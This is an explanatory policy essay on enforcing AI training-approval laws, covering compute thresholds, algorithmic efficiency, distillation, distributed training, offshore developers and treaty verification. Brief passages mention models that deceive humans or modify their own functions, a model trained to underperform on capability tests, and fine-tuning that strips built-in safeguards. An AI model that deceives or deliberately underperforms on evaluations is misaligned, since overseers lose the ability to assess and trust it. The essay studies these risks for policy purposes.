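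Defenders can answer that an honest mistake is not recklessness. Recklessness requires that the executive knew of the risk and went ahead anyway, for example by ignoring a written warning from the firm's own testers. A law that punished only intentional violations would reward managers who avoided asking for test results. Other dangerous industries already face stricter rules. Under the Clean Water Act, negligence alone can bring up to a year in prison. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, without requiring proof that he intended the violation.

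Those precedents support criminal liability more than they support the length of the sentence, since the supermarket president paid only a $250 fine. A law could reserve long sentences for people who knowingly train without approval or defy an order, set a much lower maximum for recklessness and leave negligence to civil fines. This would also preserve the difference in penalties between small and large offences that Stigler thought necessary.

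### Objections to vague offences

People can obey a law only if they can tell what it forbids. The bill forbids developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason objects that this punishes people for what a system might become. It also objects that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) only once and never defines it.

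The courts may share some of this concern. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down the part of a federal sentencing law that covered crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to guess how much risk an imagined typical case would pose. Predicting whether a trait could lead to superintelligence requires at least as much guesswork.

The bill does list six such traits, so a court would not have to start from the general phrase. According to Roll Call, they include the capacity to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions and provide "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The new department could add test methods and tell a developer in advance whether a planned system was lawful. Casar also argued that no other industry is allowed to set its own limits according to its tolerance for risk.

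The list is less useful than it seems because several of the traits are matters of degree. For example, a model that bluffs in a card game deceives humans, and a search engine gives some help to a weapons designer. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, but he called for a more measured approach and did not endorse the ban.

The crime could instead be training above a stated amount of computation without a permit. The regulator could still consider a model's dangerous traits when deciding whether to grant or withdraw the permit, since nobody would go to prison over a refused or withdrawn permit. Safety researchers would need their own permits, because some of them deliberately train models to deceive to learn how to detect deception.

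## Training that falls below the legal threshold

If the law bans training above a stated amount of computation without a permit, firms and courts know exactly where the line is. But developers keep learning to get the same performance from less computation, so firms can eventually reach, without a permit, performance that once required one. Firms can also make a model more capable in ways that a count of training computation misses or understates.

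### How fast a fixed threshold ages

Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. The time it takes to fall from C₁ to C₂ is

years = ln(C₁ ÷ C₂) ÷ ln(g).

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in about 2.1 years (ln(10) ÷ ln(3)). Scher and Thiergart applied the same rate to hardware: a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

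The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the study, now thinks the figure is too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold, developers could reach a given capability while staying below the threshold after one year instead of two.

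Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), based on experiments with small models, implies about 2.2. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt frontier development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly later models match earlier ones by any means.

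| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2-fold | 2.9 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 3.3 to 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1 year |
| Epoch AI, 80 per cent range | 2- to 50-fold | 3.3 years to 7 months |
| MIRI, catching up | 60-fold | 7 months |

The estimates differ so much because developers seldom publish how much computation they used, so researchers have to fit trends to a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computation. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a 5^12-fold improvement, or about 244 million-fold, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against reading such gaps as progress. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates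 the gains.

Small operators may not benefit from all of the measured progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Its advantage over an older design grew from 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, the threshold loses effectiveness against a firm with a small cluster more slowly than the headline rates suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the trend to runs 100,000 times larger.

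A fixed threshold still catches the newest models, because the largest developers spend their efficiency gains on bigger runs. Frontier training computation is growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). But over time, the capability that worried legislators when they wrote the law can be reached with less computation than the threshold. If the computation needed falls tenfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 10^24 in two years. Renting chips for that would cost $1.4 million at today's prices, or about $630,000 if chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 per cent a year. After just one year, a 90-day run would need 4.5 MW instead of 45 MW, and a satellite search would probably miss it.

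### Capability added after the main run

After pre-training, developers improve a model by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and a grader scores its answers. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were trained this way. According to Epoch AI, this training improved their results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have. Since those models appeared in September 2024, the frontier on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

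A rule that counts only pre-training misses these gains. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses such a rule as an example of a proxy that went wrong. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both count later stages, so for a firm that builds its own model the problem is mostly accounting. The developers of the Thomson 1 models reported their later-stage training under the EU's method, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. They estimated that share from smaller models, and *Thomson* (2026) gives values from 35 per cent in one reinforcement learning stage to 85 per cent in continued pre-training. A firm that entered 35 per cent when the true share was 56 per cent would understate a stage's compute by more than a third.

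Deciding what to count is harder when a firm starts from somebody else's open model. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the firm as a new provider only if its extra training uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. A third of Llama 3.1's total is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a firm could add more computation than the Act's threshold without taking on a provider's duties.

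A separate limit on later-stage training would close this gap. Koopmanschap and Barten list a treaty proposal that would prohibit later-stage training above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the proposal's limit for whole training runs. Renting the chips for that much computation costs about $140,000, so the limit would apply to many ordinary companies that adapt open models to their own business.

### Copying a stronger model from its answers

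Developers routinely use distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the original's performance with 3 per cent of its training computation. If that ratio held today, a firm could copy most of the performance of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio is only a rough guide to today's models.

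American companies accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September. That month, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), alleged in a joint advisory that Moonshot had used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

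The EU's AI Act counts the computation used to generate training data, but this hardly helps. Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, and the stronger model had 400 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token,

computation = (1.6 × 10^7) × 2,000 × (8 × 10^11) ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

That is about 0.25% of the EU threshold. The answers are valuable because of the computation used to train the stronger model, but the copier never reports that computation.

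Distillation mainly helps followers, since by itself it doesn't take a model beyond the one it copies. An approval regime can therefore still control who reaches a capability first. But approving a model for public sale also gives copiers something to learn from. Anthropic warns that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The three agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altered answers would also harm honest customers whom the developer suspected by mistake.

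### More computation when the model is used

A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference with extra computation during use. Ansari found that the main training thresholds, including the EU's, attach no duty to this extra computation.

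The user pays the extra cost on every use, so this route suits a few valuable tasks, such as finding a way into a bank's computers, better than a mass-market product. But running models is getting cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, work that needs 400 H100s now would need about 125 a year later, though Tadepalli stresses that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

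*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any legal measure should include computation during use. But nobody knows this figure when a developer applies for approval, and a total for all users would measure a model's popularity more than its danger. A limit on computation per task would be more sensible, but enforcing it means monitoring what individual customers do. Ansari points out that this intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

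Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that if a dangerous result takes a great deal of computation during use, only large clusters may be able to produce it, and the regulator may already be monitoring those. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring or controlling models in use and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial service. However, fine-tuning can remove the controls that developers build into the model itself.

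### Training across many sites

In an ordinary training run, the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes. This requires far less data exchange but wastes some computation, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Lawful developers are also interested, because they may not find a single power connection large enough for their next run, and Google and other companies are improving the method.

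The largest public run of this kind that Rahman cites is Covenant-72B, released in 2026. It has about 73 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. It matched the quality of Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 model from 2023. Rahman also modelled training on unregistered hardware, extrapolating well beyond such runs, and found that it could cross existing thresholds, but that the cost rises steeply with scale.

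Rahman rated six countermeasures by their effect on private evaders and their burden on everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Effect on private evaders | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Very low | Yes |
| Registering clusters by memory | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Low | Yes |
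| Caps on internet speed | High | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Medium | No |

A chip register works particularly well here because a distributed run needs more chips in total than a single cluster doing the same work. Its main weakness is that chips already sold lack built-in location checks and will stay useful for years. Barnett is slightly more hopeful than Rahman about monitoring internet traffic and suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns, but concedes that competent evaders might avoid detection.

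Using more sites makes discovery more likely, just as involving more insiders makes a leak more likely. If each site independently has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered during the run, the chance that at least one is discovered is 18 per cent for 20 sites and 99 per cent for 500. Investigators can then trace the other sites through that site's staff and invoices. Rahman advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time, because a distributed run can survive the loss of a few.

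An evader could use fewer chips for longer, but waiting has a cost of its own. While a slow run continues, a rival can start later with better chips, better methods and more money, and finish with a better model. Epoch AI's formula for the longest run worth starting is

longest run = 1 ÷ (growth in chip performance + growth in software efficiency + growth in spending),

where each term is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. With chips improving 1.37-fold per dollar, software threefold and spending 3.5-fold, the result is 1 ÷ (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) ≈ 0.38 years, or four and a half months. If software improves tenfold, it is about three months. Under a treaty that slowed all three, Rahman calculates a limit of about two years, so strict rules would also let violators be more patient.

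This conclusion rests on modelling, since no known case of illegal distributed training has tested it. The record on chip smuggling is consistent with it. Two large operations dominate Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, as one would expect if investigators find big schemes and miss small ones.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller rejects the whole approach because he does not consider "AI" a single technology. *It's just distributed computing* describes it as a general function of networked computers that has existed in primitive forms since the 1950s. An earlier paper, *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024), rejected the term as a name for something governments could regulate. On this view, a rule about AI training is a rule about computing in general, and no threshold can separate the dangerous part from the rest. The researcher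 Sara Hooker has a narrower objection. As Ansari summarises it, the link between training computation and risk is unstable, and more computation does not always mean more risk.

Defenders answer that a regulator needs only one unusual feature to act on. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* argues that advanced training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which a developer cannot buy or use without attracting attention. A rule that makes evasion slow and expensive would then be worth having even if a determined firm could get around it. Rahman defends the memory rule on the grounds that it makes evasion costlier and more complicated.

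For today's largest runs, the defenders of computing-based rules have the better argument. A run on 32,000 H100s is easy to distinguish from ordinary computing, so a law can regulate it without regulating all computing. It is much less certain how long this will last. If the computation needed kept falling tenfold a year, then after 3.3 years 16 H100s, a two-thousandth of that number, could do the same job in 90 days. If it fell threefold a year, they could do so after 6.9 years. Barnett accepts that computing-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

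The delay is valuable only if governments use it, for instance to study the first powerful models before small firms can build their own. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and if the computation needed fell tenfold each year, it would fall by a factor of 32 in that time. Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would probably also require restrictions on research that makes training more efficient. These restrictions would burden thousands of lawful researchers and be far harder to enforce than a limit on large training runs.

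### Better thresholds and what they cost lawful users

Governments could adjust the threshold, but they disagree about the direction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that would rise over time so that it affected only a few frontier systems. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests the option of covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Frontier runs are growing fivefold a year, so a model that was the largest when trained would fall outside this rule after about 17 months. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold but contains no formula for doing so, as Ansari noted in an earlier paper on hardware.

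Raising the threshold over time keeps small firms exempt, but it widens the gap between the threshold and the computation needed for a given capability. After two years the threshold would be 25 times higher, while the computation needed might be 100 times lower. A threshold based on training cost has the same problem to a lesser degree. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, set its threshold at $100 million, a sum that buys about 49 per cent more computation each year.

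Lowering the threshold would keep models with the same capability under the rule, but it would burden more developers as it fell. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by 2025. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover anyone who spends about $1.4 million on a training run, including start-ups and some universities. A regulator that had to approve each of those runs would soon have a backlog.

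Rahman's memory rule would require registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either memory (1,280 gigabytes) or computing speed. Memory matters because it limits the size of the model a site can hold. Rahman estimates that the rule would raise the cost of an illegal 10^25 FLOP run by about half and force an evader to use roughly five times as many sites for the same quality. He considers the burden low because an ordinary server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes. But Nvidia's newer chips have up to 288 gigabytes each, so five would exceed the limit. Many companies and laboratories with one modern server would therefore have to register, though registration is a much lighter duty than approval.

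Capability tests identify a dangerous model however the developer made it, including by copying or later-stage training. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI by capability, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Tests cannot replace a threshold for training approval, because there is no model to test until training has begun. A firm might also train its model to do badly on the tests. Requiring everyone training above 10^23 FLOP to run a $5,000 screening test would add less than 4 per cent to the cost of the smallest covered runs. A full review with a 90-day wait would be out of proportion for most of them.

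Rules can also apply to firms based on their revenue or their spending on AI. Such rules would cover everything a large developer does, including internal use and small models distilled from big ones, without requiring anyone to calculate FLOP for each model. Revenue alone is a poor test, because a start-up can raise billions of dollars before it sells anything, while a bank with a huge turnover may train only fraud detectors. Spending on AI development is a better test and would exclude the bank. It would still miss small firms that copy larger developers, and as training gets cheaper, more of them will be able to reach a capability that the law was meant to control.

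The least burdensome combination would put continuous duties on the developers that spend the most, require a declaration and a cheap screening test from smaller developers, and reserve full approval for very large runs and for models that score highly on the test. A small firm that declared nothing could still evade these rules, and the regulator would have to rely on chip records and informants to find it.

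## Developers and states beyond the regulator's reach

A developer abroad may have no premises to search or bank account to freeze within the regulator's jurisdiction, whereas even a small domestic firm has both. The regulator's options depend on whether it faces a domestic firm that has moved its training overseas, a foreign firm with customers in the regulator's country, or a government that builds a model in secret or shelters a company doing so.

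### A firm that moves abroad

A company can register in another country within days and send its models there in minutes, but moving the computing is much harder. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32,000 H100s. To house them, the company has to rent a suitable data centre or spend up to two years building one. The company also needs a supply of chips, and US export law covers advanced chips made in Taiwan as well as in America, because their makers use American technology.

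The US government can therefore attach conditions to exports of the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let one company in Saudi Arabia and one in the United Arab Emirates each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. If each chip does 2.5 times the work of an H100, 35,000 of them could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days. A future licence could also forbid the buyer to rent its chips to any developer without the American regulator's approval. Countries such as Britain and Japan can import the chips without a licence, so the regulator would need the host government's cooperation there.

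A law can also bind citizens abroad. In October 2022, the United States began requiring its citizens and permanent residents to have a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China. Within days, the lithography company ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers there. An approval law could forbid Americans to work on an unapproved training run anywhere, although it could not stop the developer from hiring other people.

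American prosecutors eventually reached the cryptocurrency exchange Binance even though it kept moving between countries. It left China in 2017, operated from Japan and Malta, and later claimed to have no headquarters, but it kept serving Americans. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty in a US court and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025. Prosecutors had leverage over Binance because it wanted American customers, but the guilty plea still came six years after the company launched.

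An AI developer that gave up its home market would be harder for the regulator to reach. A firm might also avoid the rule without moving its headquarters, by training through a foreign subsidiary or contractor, so the law should cover any training run that a domestic company controls.

### A foreign firm with domestic users

A government can make access to its market conditional on approval. The EU's AI Act already requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before offering a general-purpose model there, which gives the regulator someone to question. Most open models below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt from this requirement.

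Conditions like this work on companies that want the revenue. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined the American face-recognition company Clearview AI about €95 million for collecting people's photographs from the web. Clearview had no office in the EU and denied that European law applied to it. In October 2025 campaigners complained that the authorities still had no way to make it pay.

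Against such a firm, the regulator can act on the companies that connect it to users. Under a 2024 US law, app stores and hosting companies faced fines of up to $5,000 per American user if they kept serving TikTok under Chinese ownership. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the fines could have reached $850 billion. It went offline in the United States on 18 January 2025, hours before the deadline, and returned the next day after Donald Trump, then president-elect, promised to delay enforcement. Pressure on these companies can evidently stop a service of that size within hours, provided they expect the government to impose the fines.

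Regulators can also act through payment companies. In 2006 Congress prohibited gambling sites from taking payments for illegal online bets and required banks to block those payments. PartyGaming, a Gibraltar company that earned about three-quarters of its revenue in the United States, left that market within two weeks. PokerStars stayed, and prosecutors later alleged that it had disguised players' deposits as purchases from fake shops selling jewellery and golf balls. They seized its American web address in 2011, nearly five years after the law passed. Blocking payments would be even less effective against a free chatbot.

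### Restrictions on DeepSeek

DeepSeek's free chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, and several governments restricted it within weeks:

| Country | Measure in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | The privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | The app disappeared from Italian app stores |
| South Korea | The privacy regulator had new downloads suspended in February | Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy |
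| Germany | Berlin's privacy regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content in June | The two companies had to decide whether to remove it |
| Australia, Taiwan | The government banned it from official devices | Private users could still use it |

DeepSeek cooperated most with South Korea, where it admitted neglecting Korean law, appointed a local agent and made changes. In Italy, it had replied that European law did not apply to it. None of these cases tested an approval rule, since the governments objected to how DeepSeek handled data or to the security risk. An order to change a privacy policy is also much easier to obey than an order to withdraw a model until it passes safety tests.

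Blocks are also incomplete. South Koreans who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. When Italy's regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing blocks increased. A regulator can still keep most casual users and large companies off an unapproved service, but anyone determined to misuse the model would get around the block.

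### Foreign models that anyone can download

Blocking the chatbot left DeepSeek's model available. The company had published the parameters of its R1 model, and by the end of January 2025 both Microsoft and Amazon offered it on their clouds. An Italian business could still use R1 through an American company when Italian app stores no longer carried DeepSeek's app.

A regulator could require approval for any model that a commercial cloud offers, whoever built it. The large clouds would probably comply, because they have far more to lose than one model brings in. The rule would not affect people who run a model on their own servers.

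The best open models are Chinese. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American leaders by an average of seven months since 2023. If that gap holds and Chinese developers keep publishing their parameters, a regulator that refuses to approve a dangerous American model delays public access to similar abilities by roughly seven months. The delay could be longer, because other developers cannot copy the answers of a model that never goes on sale. Seven months is enough time to repair software that a new model can break into, but probably too little to prepare for new biological weapons.

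### Whether strict rules only shift development elsewhere

There is only weak evidence that AI companies would leave a country because of national approval rules, though opponents of such rules argue that companies will leave or that foreign rivals will overtake those that stay. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Meta withheld some Llama models from the EU in 2024, but withholding a product does not move any research.

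Computing power is also concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the capacity in the AI computing clusters it had identified and China had 15 per cent, though its data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. Huawei's Horinger site has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. A developer looking for a country with looser rules would find few with enough chips.

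Researchers can move more easily than factories. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of them matter to frontier development. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading 2022 conference and found that 42 per cent of the top fifth worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. But 47 per cent of that group had taken their first degree in China. If American rules made research in the United States unattractive, many of them could go elsewhere.

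The objection is stronger when it concerns rivals that already exist. If a regulator makes firms wait before each training run, the waits can add up:

lead after n runs = lead at the start − n × length of wait.

A firm with a seven-month lead would be four months ahead of its rival after one three-month wait before training, one month ahead after two, and behind after three. This assumes that the rival does not slow down and the firm does nothing useful while it waits. A wait before release sets the firm back much less, because it can train its next model in the meantime. Its public models would appear three months later, but the delay would not grow with each model. A regulator worried about foreign competition therefore has a reason to keep training approvals quick and conduct its longer reviews before release.

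Export controls preserve the lead only if the rival cannot replace the chips. According to a game-theoretic study cited by Ansari, overly strict controls can backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry. Assessments of China's progress range from "generations behind" in key areas to near parity with recent Western designs. Smuggling also supplies some of the chips that controls are meant to keep out.

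A complete national halt would lose its effect quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next developer would catch up in a couple of years if both countries stopped but nobody else did. These estimates are rough, but they explain why supporters of a long halt want a treaty.

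### A weapons programme hidden for sixteen years

A government can hide a project better than a private firm can, because it can imprison informants and order utilities to keep quiet. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long such secrecy can last.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The following year it began to expand its weapons research, using a civilian drug and vaccine organisation, later known as Biopreparat, as cover. American satellites could photograph the buildings, but a fermenter for anthrax looks much like one for vaccines.

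The first strong evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised its suspicions publicly in 1980, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the programme's scale only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991, but their hosts still denied that the programme existed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

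About 30,000 people worked for Biopreparat at its height. If the average over the 16 years before Pasechnik's defection had been that high,

rate of exposure = 1 ÷ (30,000 × 16) ≈ 2 per million people per year.

A rate based on one defection is unreliable, and many of the staff did not know the purpose of their work. Still, the result is close to Grimes's estimate of four leaks per million. At that rate, a project with a few hundred staff could easily finish before anyone talked. The Soviet programme needed years to turn research into weapons, whereas a government with enough chips needs only about a month for a frontier training run.

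### Six layers of checks on a rival state

Inspectors checking a foreign government would want evidence that does not depend on a defector. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six ways to get it, which cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a trustworthy log of its work | A state may have tampered with the design | Needs research, and perhaps new chips |
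| Network taps | A device both sides have examined intercepts data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips | Needs research, but some versions fit existing chips |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices check that declared work accounts for all activity | Nobody can yet model the expected readings well enough | Needs research and a small computer cluster that both sides trust |
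| Informants | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Loyal or frightened staff stay silent | Usable now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | People can lie | Usable now |
| Intelligence | Each state spies on the other | It cannot easily show its evidence to third parties | Usable now |

Baker and his co-authors think any one layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, with the others as backup. The three layers usable now do not offer that assurance. Their failures would also be far from independent, because a government can weaken all three at once by choosing loyal staff, isolating them and threatening their families. Scher suggests offering asylum to informants and their relatives, which might at least reduce the threat to families.

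A state can use its own laboratories to try to defeat devices attached to a chip. Ansari expects a state to be able to open and alter individual chips, but not thousands of them. A hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacturing would be more dangerous, because it would affect every chip in a production run. The realistic aim is to make tampering leave traces that inspectors can find. Nuclear inspectors use seals for the same purpose.

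Until the technology is ready, states can compensate by giving inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could count chips and install security cameras immediately if governments let them in. They also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow link to the outside, which could carry text to users but not the results of each training step. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing equipment, but a state could try to get around the limit with training methods that exchange less data.

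### A treaty with a limit of 10^24 FLOP

Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty that relies on such checks. They believe AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction, and want to stop its development until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition and control its executive council.

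The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. At the rental prices used earlier, a run at the upper limit would cost only about $1.4 million. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would cover new models well below the frontier.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40 per cent efficiency, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so

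time to reach 10^22 FLOP = 10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 18 days,

and reaching 10^24 would take about five years. An owner just below the chip limit could therefore break the approval rule in less than three weeks, but would find it very slow to break the ban. Better algorithms would erode that protection, so the treaty would also prohibit research into them.

Inspectors could not physically stop a state that cheated openly, though they might detect secret cheating. The treaty leaves existing chips in use so that people can keep running today's models. If a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, it could exceed 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours and reach 10^26 in about five weeks. Other members would have to respond within that time. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, which could lengthen the warning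 time to a decade or more, but judged their more permissive version a better balance between safety and cost.

The coalition would first respond to states that refuse to join by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. It could then impose sanctions and eventually "disrupt, slow, or impede" a state's AI project by other means. That wording could cover sabotage or force, and a nuclear-armed state might treat either as an act of war. The treaty's last resort is therefore least credible against the countries most able to build a frontier model.

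Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has other drawbacks. Countries would give up useful advances, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might leak secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more, since a handful of people might control the first superintelligence. How convincing this is depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, which experts disagree widely about. Scher and colleagues also acknowledged that governments lacked the political will to adopt the proposal.

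### Twenty-eight ways to check limits on research

A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips, because many useful experiments fit on a very small cluster. Scher's June 2026 catalogue lists 28 mechanisms, five of which support compliance without strictly being verification:

- eight for secret projects, such as informants, international search warrants and sting operations;
- twelve for known developers, such as resident auditors and screening of their code by an AI system;
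- five for monitored chips, such as allowing them to run only approved models;
- three for preventing the spread of dangerous models, algorithms and data.

The most ingenious of these uses monitored data centres to detect secret research. Suppose a state discovers a better training method in a secret laboratory with a few dozen chips. To benefit fully, it has to try the method on a large cluster, where inspectors would review the code for every large run and ask about any technique that nobody had published or declared. The check fails if the state also has a large secret data centre, and Scher considers that possibility the hardest problem.

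Informants, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from staff would be easy to introduce, but most ways of checking what chips are doing need more research first. Scher also thinks a legal ban would itself cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most scientists and investors obey the law. This is an informal guess, and it assumes people expect the ban to be enforced.

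Automation could undermine the checks that are ready now, because a secret project that uses AI systems to do its research has few staff who might defect. Inspectors would then depend more on finding hidden data centres, and fewer potential informants could help them do so.

### The diplomatic position at the end of 2026

No government has proposed a treaty of this kind, and the Trump administration has opposed one in principle. After the 2025 G20 summit, Deccan Herald reported that the United States had rejected centralised international control of AI. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had called for a global compact on the technology at the summit.

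The United States chaired the G20 in 2026. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20 Research Group, 2026), an agreement dated 2 September, presents AI mainly as a source of productivity and growth. Support for the accompanying objectives (G20, 2026) is explicitly voluntary.

At a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. The two governments also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The incident channel could help both sides avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not let either inspect the other.

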